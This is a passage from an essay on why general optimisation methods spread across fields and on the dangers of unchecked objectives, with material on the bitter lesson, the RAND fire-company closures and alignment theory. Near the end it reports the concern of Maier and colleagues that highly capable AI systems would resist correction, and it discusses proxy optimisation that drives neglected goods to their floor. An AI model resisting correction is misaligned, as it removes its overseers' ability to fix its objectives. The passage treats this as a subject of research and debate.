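| RoseTTAFold | Engineered, uses evolutionary relatives | 0.780 | 0.654 |
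| ESMFold | Engineered, uses a protein language model | 0.853 | 0.701 |
| SimpleFold, 3 billion parameters | Plain transformer | 0.837 | 0.720 |
| SimpleFold, 100 million parameters | Plain transformer | 0.803 | 0.611 |

The largest SimpleFold reaches 97 per cent of AlphaFold2's score on the easier test but only 85 per cent on the harder one, CASP14, so AlphaFold2's engineering still helps where folding is difficult. Scale also helps most on CASP14, where going from the smallest SimpleFold to the largest closes nearly half of the gap to AlphaFold2. Some of that gain may come from data, because the largest model was trained on more than four times as many structures as the others.

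SimpleFold also keeps much of the biology outside its main network. It processes each sequence with a protein language model that other researchers had already trained. It groups atoms by amino acid and gets a reference shape for each amino acid from a rule-based chemistry program. About 160,000 of its training structures came from the main public archive of experimental results, and the other 8.6 million or more were predictions by earlier models, including AlphaFold2. SimpleFold therefore learned partly from the engineered systems it might replace. This suggests that a field can discard expert design once that design has produced enough data, which is a weaker claim than Sutton's claim that the design was a detour.

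Wang and colleagues also kept the field's own standard of success in the training objective, though they dropped much of what biologists knew about how to predict a fold. Along with a general-purpose loss, they trained on a term adapted from LDDT, a measure of whether the distances between nearby atoms are right, which structural biologists use to judge predictions.

### Does human design disappear or move?

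The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within about a week in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that human ingenuity had only moved elsewhere. The convolutional networks that succeeded at image labelling have a front end that people designed to treat an object as the same wherever it appears in the picture. Brooks thought that making a network learn this would be pedantic and take vastly more computation. He also described a network that read a stop sign with tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. People know that stop signs are red, but that network could not reliably recognise colour. Brooks argued that fixing this with more training images would shift the human work to collecting and labelling them. People also design the networks and the specialised chips that run them.

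His first example is now out of date. Vision transformers, introduced in 2020, do without most of the built-in convolution, and with enough training data they matched or beat the convolutional networks of the time.

His broader point, that a lot of the useful work had gone into data, has held up better. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small language models on combinations of each year's published model design and each year's public text collection, from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computing needed for a given test score 12-fold, and better model designs cut it 3.7-fold. Patel and Han warn that careful selection may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to absorb mediocre text.

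Computation then began to replace human effort in choosing training text, too. People had in effect chosen the text in the 2019 collection, which contained web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025 developers were choosing text with a trained classifier that predicts which text will improve the model.

How fast methods spread depends on how much expert work each new field requires, whereas Brooks's argument is about total human effort. A better chip or network design can be used for speech, proteins and law, but a catalogue of English speech sounds is useful mainly for English speech. Methods could therefore spread faster even if total effort stayed constant or grew, provided more of it went into parts that many fields can use. Labels are harder to share, because people often have to produce them again for each new task.

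Brooks also expected cost to become a barrier, because Moore's law was slowing and only very large companies could afford the biggest training runs. He was right about the companies, but Roodman measured a steep fall in the cost of reaching a given score, and that fall has let AI come into ordinary use despite high costs at the frontier.

### The no-free-lunch theorems

David Wolpert and William Macready published the no-free-lunch theorems for optimisation in 1997, and people sometimes cite them as proof that no general method can be best. Take a finite set X of options, a finite set Y of possible scores, and every function f from X to Y. An algorithm a tries m different options, choosing each one in light of the scores so far, and ends with a list d of m scores. For any two algorithms a₁ and a₂,

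Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂)

where each sum runs over all the functions f. So if every objective is equally likely, every algorithm has the same chance of producing any particular list of scores.

With three options and scores of 0 or 1, for example, there are eight possible functions. An algorithm that tries two options finds a 1 on six of the eight, whichever two it tries, so one designed to look for low scores does as well as one designed to look for high scores.

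That last result suggests why the theorems have little bearing on real problems. They give equal weight to every function, and almost all functions have no pattern for any algorithm to use. With 1,000 options and scores of 0 or 1, listing all the scores takes 1,000 bits, and fewer than one function in 10²⁹ has a description of 900 bits or less. Most real problems are of this rare kind. For example, if you move the atoms of a well-predicted protein very slightly, the prediction stays about as good. In 2001 Schumacher, Vose and Whitley made the condition more precise. For a set of equally likely functions, algorithms tie only if the set also contains every function you can make by shuffling the scores among the options. Shuffling the scores of all possible protein shapes produces a problem that biologists don't face.

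The theorems imply that a method which works in many fields must exploit something those fields have in common, so "general" has to mean general across the problems people meet. The theorems don't favor hand-built methods either, since these perform the same as every other method when averaged over all possible problems.

### Are language models an instance?

In a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton treated it as an open question whether large language models, which look like the bitter lesson's greatest success, are an example of it. They use enormous amounts of computing, but they also take in a great deal of human knowledge through text, and the supply of text is limited. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. Language models would then be another case in which relying on human knowledge helped at first but later held back progress.

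Rogers separates a "hard" reading of the lesson, in which scale is all you need, from a "soft" one, in which approaches that rely on human knowledge have historically lost to those that rely on computation. She also asks whose knowledge is meant. Language models fit the soft reading well if it means only what researchers write into a program, since nobody hand-codes grammar rules into these models, but badly if it includes everything that millions of other people wrote. That text helps explain why one model can be used in so many fields, since people have written about nearly all of them. But medical text mostly records what doctors think and do, which does not by itself test whether patients recovered.

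Learning by trial and error adds a great deal to training on text. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet models were almost equally good at predicting text after their first stage of training, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. The comparison is rough because the companies measure text prediction on different data and the evaluation settings varied. The results partly fit Sutton's expectation, though reinforcement learning here builds on human text rather than replacing it.

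### If algorithms matter more than computing

More recently, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. He added that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. He was discussing how to pace AI development, not Sutton's essay, but if better algorithms drive most of the progress, cheap computing looks less like the ultimate cause.

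Estimates of algorithmic progress differ a lot. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites an earlier finding that the computing needed to reach a given capability fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. Its own estimate for 2023 to 2025 is 16- to 60-fold a year, for models catching up with a level that others had already reached. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates about sixfold a year. All three rates are higher than that of Moore's law, which at one doubling every two years gives about 1.4-fold a year.

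Much of this progress is still the kind Sutton favours. His target was built-in knowledge of a particular field, and a training method that gets more out of each operation is not knowledge of chess or phonetics. Researchers also need computing to find better algorithms. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress is proportional to

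(research labour)^0.55 × (computing for experiments)^0.45

Doubling only the computing for experiments would then speed up progress by about 37 per cent, and doubling only the labour by about 46 per cent. The exponents are assumptions, but it is hard to see how researchers could tell good ideas from bad ones without testing them.

Some algorithms also bring large gains only at large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a made-up example of a design that saves about 10 per cent in a small training run and makes a very large one four times as efficient. Patel and Han similarly suggest that better model designs helped mainly by making it possible to use larger amounts of computing.

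Kaplan's claim therefore counts against the hard reading, and it implies that some of the progress came from better ideas rather than cheaper chips. Kaplan still considers computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Both causes have much the same effect on the spread of general methods, because cheaper chips and better general algorithms each lower the cost of reaching a given level of performance in many fields at once.

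### The objective came with the game

The rules of chess and Go define winning, so a program can score each finished game itself, correctly and with very little computation, however strong or strange the play. AlphaZero's objective was 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. If the aim is to win, this objective needs hardly any validation, because it measures exactly that. Mathematics comes close to this when a computer can check the proof.

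In the other fields, the standard had to come from people rather than from search or learning. Speech researchers compared their systems' output with human transcripts, and vision researchers used human labels. Protein researchers used structures that laboratories had determined by experiment, often over months.

Sutton wants AI systems that can discover as people do, not systems that contain what people have already discovered. This is advice about how to reach a goal. The record he cites is good evidence that general methods work best when the goal is given, but it is no evidence that people can also use general methods to get the goals.

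His choice of cases also hides the difficulty. Researchers can agree that a general method has won only where they already agree on how to measure success, so a list of clear victories will contain few fields without a trusted measure. The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts that computing plus general methods keeps winning, but asks which problems are close enough to search and learning for this to continue. The lack of a good score plausibly limits where these methods succeed, but it limits where people use them much less, because people can train a learner on any score.

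## The law of the instrument: people apply the tools they know

According to the law of the instrument, a method spreads because people who already know it apply it to new problems, even ones it suits badly. Explanations based on easy reuse and cheap computing depend instead on what the method can do.

The philosopher Abraham Kaplan presented the idea at a conference of education researchers in 1962 and published it in *The Conduct of Inquiry* (1964). He wrote that a small boy with a hammer "will find that everything he encounters needs pounding". The psychologist Abraham Maslow gave the better-known version in *The Psychology of Science* (1966), just after describing an automatic car wash that washed cars very well but treated everything that entered it as a car.

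Abraham Kaplan also observed that scientists tend to formulate problems so that solving them requires the techniques they are good at. This is harder to notice than applying the wrong tool to the original problem, because the scientist gets a correct answer to the reformulated one. For anyone using an optimiser, reformulating the problem includes choosing the objective.

Sometimes people apply a familiar method out of habit. It comes to mind first, and they never see the alternative. Showing them something better can break the habit. People may also keep using a method because their organisation or profession has invested training, equipment and reputations in it. They may see the alternative clearly and still have reasons not to take it, because switching wouldn't recover that investment. Warren Buffett complained of this in 1984, when he wrote that finance scholars used certain mathematics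 because the data were there and they had worked hard to learn the skills.

### Water jars and chess positions

The psychologist Abraham Luchins measured the habit in 1942 with an arithmetic puzzle in which people used three jars to measure out a given amount of water. With jars of 21, 127 and 3 units and a target of 100, they could fill the second jar, then pour from it to fill the first jar once and the third twice (127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100). One group practised on five problems that this method solved. They then got problems such as jars of 23, 49 and 3 with a target of 20, where the same method still works but 23 − 3 is much quicker.

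About four in five of the practised group used the long recipe on the first two such problems, compared with fewer than one in a hundred of the people who had skipped the practice. Luchins also set a problem with jars of 28, 76 and 3 and a target of 25, where the recipe gives 42 and only the short method works. Sixty-four per cent of the practised group failed to solve it, compared with 5 per cent of the others. Having people write "Don't be blind" on their answer sheets reduced the effect but did not remove it.

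Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet found the same habit in expert chess players in 2008. They used a position with a well-known checkmate in five moves and a less familiar one in three. Players who found the familiar mate said they were looking for a quicker one, but eye tracking showed that they kept looking at squares that mattered for the mate they had already found. When the researchers changed the position so that the familiar mate no longer worked, players of similar strength found the three-move mate. In a related study the same year, experts shown a position with a familiar solution performed like players about three standard deviations weaker, though the effect was smaller in stronger players.

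In *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, Sheridan and Reingold (2013) found a limit to this habit by varying how good the familiar move was. When it was good but not the best, the players who chose it kept looking at it throughout. When it was a blunder, every expert and most novices avoided it. Chess players can see a blunder by working out the next few moves, but few people who use familiar methods elsewhere get such a quick warning.

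### From submarines to fire engines

Operations research, the use of mathematics to plan operations, developed during the Second World War, and the RAND Corporation grew out of that work for the US Air Force. By the late 1960s RAND was looking for civilian customers. *Improving Emergency Responsiveness with Management Science* (Green and Kolesar, 2004) gives a partly first-hand account, since Peter Kolesar was one of the modellers. New York's budget director wanted a similar institute for the city's problems, failed to get money for it from the Ford Foundation, and went to RAND. The New York City-RAND Institute began work for the fire department in 1968, at first mainly with military analysts.

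The department's alarms had risen from 116,000 in 1963 to 227,000 in 1968, with almost no increase in firefighting resources. Many people favoured a new communications system, but the researchers persuaded the department that the more basic questions were where to station fire companies (crews with their engine or ladder truck) and how many to send to an alarm. The researchers may well have been right, but these were also the kind of questions that operations researchers knew how to answer.

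They did not work only from their desks. They slept in firehouses, went to fires and spent months repairing the department's punch-card records. Kolesar had studied under B. O. Koopman, whose wartime theory of search helped the hunt for submarines, and he wanted an equally simple law for fire protection. The team arrived at one. If N available companies cover an area A, the average distance from a fire to the nearest company is roughly

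D = k√(A/N)

where k is a constant. Halving the distance therefore takes four times as many companies. A second formula, which the team fitted to timed runs, converts distance into travel time.

Under the square-root rule, closing one company in a district that has ten increases the average distance by about 5 per cent, while closing one in a district of the same size that has three increases it by about 22 per cent. A planner who wants to lose as little response time as possible will therefore look first at districts with many companies, and New York had put many companies in the districts that burned most. Thomson's (2012) central criticism in *Fire Department Performance Management* is that the areas with fast response were the areas with heavy losses.

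Counting each district's fires favours the busier district. In *An Approach to Solving Municipal Emergency Service Deployment Problems*, Walker (1974) gave the institute's trustees the example of a city with ten fire companies and two districts of about equal size, one with many fires and one with few. Minimising the total response time to all fires puts eight companies in the busy district and two in the quiet one, while equalising the average response time puts five in each. By the square root law, the eight-to-two split is best when the busy district has eight times as many fires. Walker told the trustees that there was no single correct answer. Even with response time as the measure, someone still had to decide how much each district's response time should count.

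### Closing fire companies

In November 1972 the city disbanded six of its 375 companies and moved seven others, according to *Improving the Deployment of New York City Fire Companies*, the modellers' 1975 account. The project as a whole saved about $5 million a year on a budget of $375 million. A budget crisis followed, and the mayor's office asked for more closures. By 1978, Green and Kolesar report, the department had closed 24 company locations and permanently disbanded ten of the companies. The firefighters' union and the affected neighbourhoods sued, and the strength of the analysis helped the city win.

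The modellers knew that response time was a proxy. Carter and Ignall (1970), in *A Simulation Model of Fire Department Operations*, discussed using internal measures of performance in place of global ones. In a 1975 passage that Thomson quotes, the modellers presumed that faster response would save lives and property "even though the magnitude of the effects is unknown".

They did a good deal of validation, mostly of the formulas. *Using Simulation to Develop and Validate Analytic Models* (Ignall, Kolesar and Walker, 1978) describes how they tested simple models against detailed simulations of the city's fire and police operations. Such tests can show that a formula predicts response time well, but not how much a minute of response time matters.

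RAND's *Fire Severity and Response Distance* (1977) provided evidence on that five years after the first closures. It covered 115,000 structural fires from 1968 to 1970. The share of fires that were already serious when the first company arrived rose with distance in nine of ten comparisons, typically by about 5 per cent per extra mile in buildings that were not fireproof. So the proxy and fire severity moved in the same direction. But all of these fires came before the closures, so the study could not test the longer distances and heavier workloads that the closures might create.

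### The critics and the modellers' defence

The journalist Joe Flood criticized the models in a 2010 article, which Benjamin (2019) reposted in *Why the Bronx burned (Joe Flood 2010)*. Flood argues that RAND chose response time because it was the one part of firefighting that was easy to quantify. One model assumed that companies were always at their stations, but in the Bronx every company in a neighbourhood could be out at once. Politics distorted the results further. A retired chief told Flood that if the models picked a firehouse near a judge's home, the department could skip down the list to one in a poorer neighbourhood.

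Wallace and Wallace (2017), in *Benign Neglect and Planned Shrinkage*, go further and blame the cuts for an epidemic of fires and abandoned buildings. In their account, fire spreads through a district's housing like a contagious disease, so weaker fire service leads to more fires. RAND's later model for siting firehouses used past alarm frequencies. If the Wallaces are right, the closures changed the alarm frequencies that the planners had treated as fixed, which is a causal Goodhart failure.

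The modellers argue that the city had to make cuts anyway and that their work found the least harmful ones. Green and Kolesar acknowledge that other considerations also mattered, some of them overtly political. The Wallaces attacked the models in the journal *Management Science* in 1980. Chaiken, Ignall and colleagues replied in *Response to Communication on Rand-HUD Fire Models* (1980) that the Wallaces were repeating old allegations in response to a paper that barely mentioned New York.

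The most detailed rebuttal of Flood's book is Catherine O'Hagan Wolfe's *“The Fires...” by Joe Flood*. She is apparently a relative of the fire chief whom Flood blames, so her judgements of motive deserve caution, but many of her figures are easy to check. Flood wrote that one Bronx census tract went from 836 buildings in 1970 to nine in 1980. Wolfe shows that 836 matches the census count of housing units, which rose to 1,009. She also counts ten fire companies opened and five closed in the Bronx between 1965 and 1977. Her claim that RAND was not present when officials made the decisions is only a limited defence, because according to RAND's *A Model for Predicting Average Fire Company Travel Times*, the city based some of its changes partly on RAND's analysis.

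The charge that the models caused the destruction of the Bronx by fire remains unproven. Alarms had nearly doubled before the first closure, and testing the charge would require comparing districts that lost fire companies with similar districts that kept them, which can't be done with Flood's and Wolfe's totals. The modellers' own words give good support to the narrower charge that the city closed companies using an objective whose link to lives and property nobody had measured.

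The case is a mixed example of the law of the instrument. Self-interest clearly mattered. RAND wanted non-military work, and the academics on the team, none of whom had tenure, wanted publications. Green and Kolesar describe the more elegant models as "partly a side payment to the research team", while the simplest model proved the most influential. From 1969 the US housing department paid for some of the basic models because one of its officials wanted quick results and a reasonable guarantee of success, according to Walker. The department later worried that the methods would work only in large cities. The researchers were convinced that many would work elsewhere, and proposed a second contract to try them in smaller cities. Under that contract they also applied the methods to ambulances, which they had never analysed in New York.

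Yet the same researchers noticed when a tool didn't suit the problem. Yonkers was already sending fewer companies to some alarms, much as New York did to spare its exhausted crews. But Yonkers had fewer than five false alarms a day, and its busiest company made 1,100 runs a year, compared with more than 8,000 in New York. Walker reports that his team advised Yonkers to send more companies, which would improve the response to about 100 structural fires a year.

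### Portable solutions and data-rich science

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) describe a similar risk in machine learning, which they call the portability trap. Computer scientists learn to value generality itself, and the easiest way to make a solution work in many settings is to leave out whatever is particular to each. The same classifier can then rank job applicants, borrowers or defendants, even though what counts as a fair or useful ranking differs among the three and depends on people and institutions outside the program. The argument is conceptual and doesn't measure how often this happens.

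Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) used much more data in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*. They used a language model to search 41.3 million natural science papers from 1980 to 2025 for ones that used AI, from early machine learning to today's chatbots. The model identified 310,957, or 0.75 per cent, and its classifications agreed well with those of human experts on a sample. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used AI could expect to lead a project after 7.33 years, compared with 8.70 for those who didn't.

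To measure breadth, Hao and colleagues mapped each paper to a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar topics lie close together, and compared how far random batches of papers spread out. AI papers were 4.63 per cent less spread out than other papers, and they were less spread out in more than 70 per cent of over two hundred subfields. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22 per cent less likely to cite one another. How much a topic's researchers used AI was related to the availability of data, but had almost no relation to the topic's popularity, earlier impact or funding.

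The career advantage is probably smaller than it looks. The analysis counts anyone with at least one AI paper as an AI user, so people who publish more have more chances to qualify. If AI papers were distributed at random, a scientist with three papers would have about a 2 per cent chance of having at least one, and a scientist with thirty about 20 per cent. The advantages in output and citations remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, which deals with some of this problem, but they acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause. The 4.63 per cent narrowing is also for AI papers relative to others. AI is used in under 1 per cent of papers, so science as a whole can't have narrowed by anything like that much.

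The study fits Abraham Kaplan's remark about formulating problems better than the image of the hammer. Scientists seem to choose questions that AI can answer, and the rewards give them a reason to continue. If they were using AI on everything within reach, its use would have little to do with the supply of data. AI may suit each question they choose well, while questions with little data, such as those about the origins of natural phenomena, get less attention.

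### When the familiar tool is a sensible first try

Using a familiar tool is often the right decision. In 1963 the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby accepted the law but drew the opposite lesson from it. He wrote that the computer program might be his field's current hammer, but that nobody could judge its value without trying it.

Simple arithmetic supports Colby. Suppose trying the familiar tool takes effort c and works with probability p, while learning a new tool takes effort k and always works. Starting with the familiar tool and switching if it fails takes c + (1 − p)k on average, which is less than k whenever c is less than pk. If the new tool takes ten times as much effort, the familiar one is worth trying first whenever its chance of success is above 10 per cent.

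This assumes that people notice when the familiar tool has failed. If c is 1, k is 10 and p is one half, trying the familiar tool first leads to an average loss of 6. If people notice only half of the failures, and each unnoticed failure adds a loss of 40, the average rises to 13.5, which is worse than the loss of 10 from learning the new tool at the start. Chess players can notice a blunder within minutes, but the siting model in New York would have returned a list of closures whether or not response time was the right objective. People were still arguing about the results nearly forty years later.

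So the objection holds where failure is easy to see. Otherwise, a low-effort first try can become permanent, and an organisation that has invested in the tool has little reason to fund a test that might end its use.

### What each explanation predicts

All three explanations can be true of the same case. New York's modellers reused work they had already paid for, used computers that had only recently become able to run the simulations, and brought habits from military planning. But the explanations lead to different expectations about who will adopt a method next and how carefully they will check its objective.

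| | Economics of reuse | Bitter lesson | Law of the instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who adopts | Users who gain more than the tool costs them, starting with those who gain most | Fields where more computing lets a general method overtake expert-built ones | People who know the method and organisations that have invested in it |
| Whether the method fits the problem | Usually well enough to pay for itself | Well, where people agree on how to measure success | Unreliably, or only after people restate the problem to suit it |
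| Whether adopters have reason to check the objective | Yes, if they bear the losses from a bad one | Only in part: they need a score to show progress, but can progress on a poor one | Little, since a check might show that they need a different tool |

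## The case for worry: optimising power spreads faster than checked objectives

Whichever explanation of the spread is right, people have more reason to use a powerful method as it improves, but they have reason to check its objective only under certain conditions, if at all. Several writers on AI expect this to end badly. Their argument goes back to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

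### Wiener's warning and its condition

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, attacked the common belief that machines can produce only what people put into them. Checkers programs could already beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. He then imagined a machine learning to fight a nuclear war. Nobody could train it on real wars, so it would have to learn from a war game. If the game's rules for victory differ from what the country wants, the machine may win "a nominal victory on points" at the cost of national survival.

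In a milder example, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum output and goes bankrupt with a huge stock of bottles that nobody will buy. He could have stopped the machines at any time, but he learns six months too late that he should have. Wiener compared this to ataxia, in which a patient with healthy muscles can't stand up because he can't sense where his limbs are.

Wiener concluded that people who use such a machine need to be certain that its goal is "the purpose which we really desire". The middle of his sentence limits this warning to machines that act so fast and irrevocably that we lack the information to intervene in time, but later writers often leave that part out. Dantzig's diet program had a faulty objective for four menus in a row, but it did him no harm because he looked at each menu before following it. Wiener added that the trouble arises whenever two controllers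 work on very different time scales, whichever is faster. For example, New York took years to close its fire companies, but evidence on the harm from slower responses took even longer to arrive.

### Russell's standard model

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a leading AI textbook, thinks the problem lies in how whole fields define their work. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) describes a "standard model" in which people define an objective and the machine does the rest. Control theorists minimise a cost function, operations researchers maximise rewards, statisticians minimise expected loss, and economists maximise utility or welfare. All of them take the objective as given. Russell writes in *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* that none of these fields offers much guidance on how to identify the purposes people really want.

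A method can therefore pass easily from one of these fields to another without anyone in either field being responsible for checking what it is for. In his slides *Provably Beneficial AI*, Russell (2017) points out that a civil engineer says "I design bridges" without needing to add that they don't fall down. He wants AI researchers to think of benefit to people as part of what their job means, too.

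The optimiser usually won't check the objective either. In the 80,000 Hours interview *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*, Russell explained that common kinds of reinforcement learner don't represent their objective. The reward comes from the training process, so the learner has no objective to examine or doubt. A modern language model can discuss its objective, but that gives it no independent evidence that the objective is right.

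Russell proposes machines that are uncertain about what people want and learn it from their behaviour. Such a machine would have a reason to ask questions and let people switch it off. But it would also need a good theory of human error, because if it assumed that every chess player was perfectly rational, it would conclude that the loser had wanted to lose.

Russell's complaint is fair about how people build optimisers but too strong about the fields as a whole. Economists have long studied how to elicit preferences, psychologists have methods for testing whether an exam measures what it should, and medical researchers validate endpoints. But organisations can adopt an optimiser without acquiring this expertise. A hospital, for example, can buy a scheduling program without hiring anyone who knows how to validate its objective.

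Leaving the objective to outsiders can also be good design, as Gans (2026) argues on economic grounds in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*. Users want different things and change their minds, so under certain conditions a developer does best to train a model that gives accurate probabilities and let each user decide afterwards how bad each kind of error is. If a clinic considers a missed illness nine times as bad as a false alarm, it should treat anyone whose probability of illness is above 1/(1 + 9), or 10 per cent.

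The result depends on users applying the right rule. A clinic that leaves the cut-off at 50 per cent will send home a patient with a 30 per cent risk, for an expected loss of 2.7, compared with 0.7 if it had treated the patient. Gans finds that building the preference into the model can be better when users struggle to apply the rule. So the separation that Russell criticises may be efficient, but it leaves the objective to the final user.

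### Christiano on what people can measure

Russell's argument explains why objectives go unchecked. *What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, gives a reason to expect the problem to grow. Trial and error works only on things people can measure. A campaign can use it to learn how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not to help Bob decide whether he should, because no measurable result would show whether the help was good. Similarly, it is easier to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime.

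Christiano expects machine learning to widen the existing gap between the two kinds of goal by searching through far more strategies than people could try. Both kinds may become easier to achieve, but he worries about their relative strength, because persuasion and honest advice compete to influence the same voters.

He expects people to cope for a while by noticing bad proxies, improving them and adding rules against abuse. As the systems grow more complicated, this repair work becomes too hard for unaided human judgement. People then need trial and error for the repairs too, which requires another measure.

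This argument can hold even if everyone is careful. A company's profit may be an excellent guide to what its owners want but a poor guide to what its customers want. Whether an objective is validated depends partly on whose aims it is checked against, and a firm has little reason to check its objective against the aims of anyone but its owners.

### The argument in premises

Put together, the case looks something like this:

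1. Search gets cheaper to reuse, because a better general-purpose method needs less adaptation for each new use. (Empirical.)
2. Validation must be redone in each domain, so its cost falls more slowly than the cost of search. (Empirical.)
3. Many adopters skip validation and act on the results before anyone corrects the objective. (Empirical.)
4. Strong optimisation finds the places where proxy and aim diverge. (A mathematical result under certain conditions. Whether real uses meet those conditions is empirical.)
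5. Therefore, as methods improve, a large share of their uses will have unvalidated objectives, and those objectives will do more harm.

The first premise has the best support, including Roodman's estimate that the cost of a given level of AI performance falls 13-fold a year. The second is plausible but has much less evidence. A score for how filling a food is would be useless to a fire department, but some objectives, such as lower fuel costs, mean much the same thing in every industry. Validation can also go out of date within a single domain. Maier and colleagues describe a recommendation system that changes its users' behaviour over time, and with it the data its developers relied on.

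Writers who make this case often leave the third premise unstated, though the argument depends heavily on it. Without it, the first two show only that checking becomes a larger share of the total cost, which matters most to late adopters who can afford the tool but not the checking. Wiener's condition also matters, since an adopter who can spot and reverse a mistake in time may not need to check much in advance.

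The fourth premise is about harm, not how common unvalidated objectives are. It could be true even if nearly every adopter checked carefully.

### A theorem about what the proxy leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) give a mathematical version of the fourth premise in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. They describe the world by L attributes, s₁ to s_L, that a person cares about. The person's benefit, U(s), rises with every attribute. So does C(s), which represents the demands on limited resources, and only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible. No attribute sᵢ can fall below its floor, bᵢ. The person gives a machine a proxy that rises with some attributes and ignores at least one, and the machine raises the proxy as far as possible.

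Their first theorem is that if this process settles at some state, every omitted attribute ends up at its floor. The proof is by contradiction. If an omitted attribute were still above its floor, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a counted attribute. That would raise the proxy, so the process could not have settled.

The second theorem gives the exact condition under which ending at the floor can be disastrous. For every level u, the possible states with a benefit of at least u must form a compact set (closed and bounded). Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction must be either impossible or bad. When this condition holds, fully optimising any incomplete proxy pushes the benefit below any given level, provided the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. Diminishing returns guarantee the condition if the attributes contribute separately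 to benefit and resource use, and if raising any attribute always uses at least some minimum amount of resources per unit.

Take two goods, a and b, with a total budget of 10. The benefit is √a + √b, and the proxy counts only a.

| a (the proxy's score) | b | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 7 | 4.38 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 7 | 3 | 4.38 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

Starting from the top row, raising a increases the benefit until a and b are evenly split. Raising it further reduces the benefit, though the score keeps going up. Nearly two-thirds of the fall from the peak comes from the last unit added to a, because b is most valuable when hardly any is left. An optimiser that gets 90 per cent of the way to the maximum score delivers 89 per cent of the best possible benefit, while one that reaches the maximum delivers 71 per cent.

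The harm is limited here because b can't fall below zero. Suppose instead that b can be negative and that the benefit is −2⁻ᵃ − 2⁻ᵇ, where less negative is better. Splitting the budget evenly gives a benefit of about −0.06. Fully optimising a gives about −1,024 if b can fall to −10, and about −1 million if b can fall to −20.

A powerful optimiser may also increase the budget, which the theorem treats as fixed. In the square-root example, a budget of 20 spent entirely on a gives √20, or 4.47, the same as an even split of 10, which was the best use of the old budget. In the debt example, no increase in a makes up for the loss of b. Whether a bigger budget can compensate people therefore depends largely on how far the neglected goods can fall, which will differ between, say, the variety in a video feed and the water under a city.

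Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being extremely hard, so the designers put only revenue and engagement in the proxy. Total benefit is the sum of the four attributes, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The best total is 20, with each attribute at 5. Fully optimising the proxy gives a total of about 14, with diversity and well-being at zero.

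This example illustrates only the first theorem, though they present it as a case of the second. Pushing well-being below zero would use up resources here, because the square of a negative number is positive, so the machine has no reason to do it and the loss is limited. The second theorem's more alarming conclusion holds only if neglected goods can keep falling and keep freeing up resources as they do.

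### How far "Take Goodhart Seriously" gets

Maier and colleagues aim for a more general conclusion in *Take Goodhart Seriously*. They start with what they call the Objective Satisfaction Assumption, the belief that training produces a system that optimises its stated objective. The assumption fails for three reasons. The network may be unable to represent the ideal solution (approximation error), the training data are only a sample of the world (estimation error), and training stops before it finds the best available network (optimisation error). The system's shortfall on its objective is the sum of these three errors. None of them can be negative, so the assumption holds only if all three are zero, and in practice none is.

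This is correct but shows little, because even a tiny error refutes the assumption. Two of the errors may even help, since a system that can't represent the highest-scoring behaviour, or stops before finding it, optimises a flawed proxy less strongly. Estimation error is more worrying because it changes the objective itself. A network trained on photographs to recognise insects may learn to look for leaves instead.

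Maier and colleagues next argue that the objective also misses part of what the developer wants, and that strong optimisation then plausibly makes things worse by default. This relies on results like El-Mhamdi and Hoang's, in which whether optimisation does harm depends on whether very large discrepancies between the objective and the goal are more common than very large values of the goal. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the proofs cover only specific families of distributions, but they argue that the conclusion extends to general-purpose AI because the discrepancy can grow along any of the many dimensions the objective doesn't constrain.

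Having many dimensions does not by itself give the discrepancy a thick tail. If the discrepancy is the sum of many small, independent errors, it will tend towards a normal distribution, in which extreme values are very rare. It has a thick tail if a single error can be enormous, or if the errors are correlated. Competition for resources would make them correlated, so the general claim may rest on much the same assumption as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem. The claim is a conjecture that still needs measurements to support it, and "plausible default" describes it fairly.

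Because nobody can find the breaking point in advance, Maier and colleagues call for a limit on how strongly developers optimise general-purpose systems, either by stopping training early or by restricting model size. Marklund and colleagues list Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper among several that consider such limits. But without knowing the breaking point, developers can't tell how large a safety margin a limit leaves. They could instead proceed in steps and check after each one, but Maier and colleagues doubt that this would be safe, because they expect highly capable systems to resist correction.

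### When neglected goods don't compete

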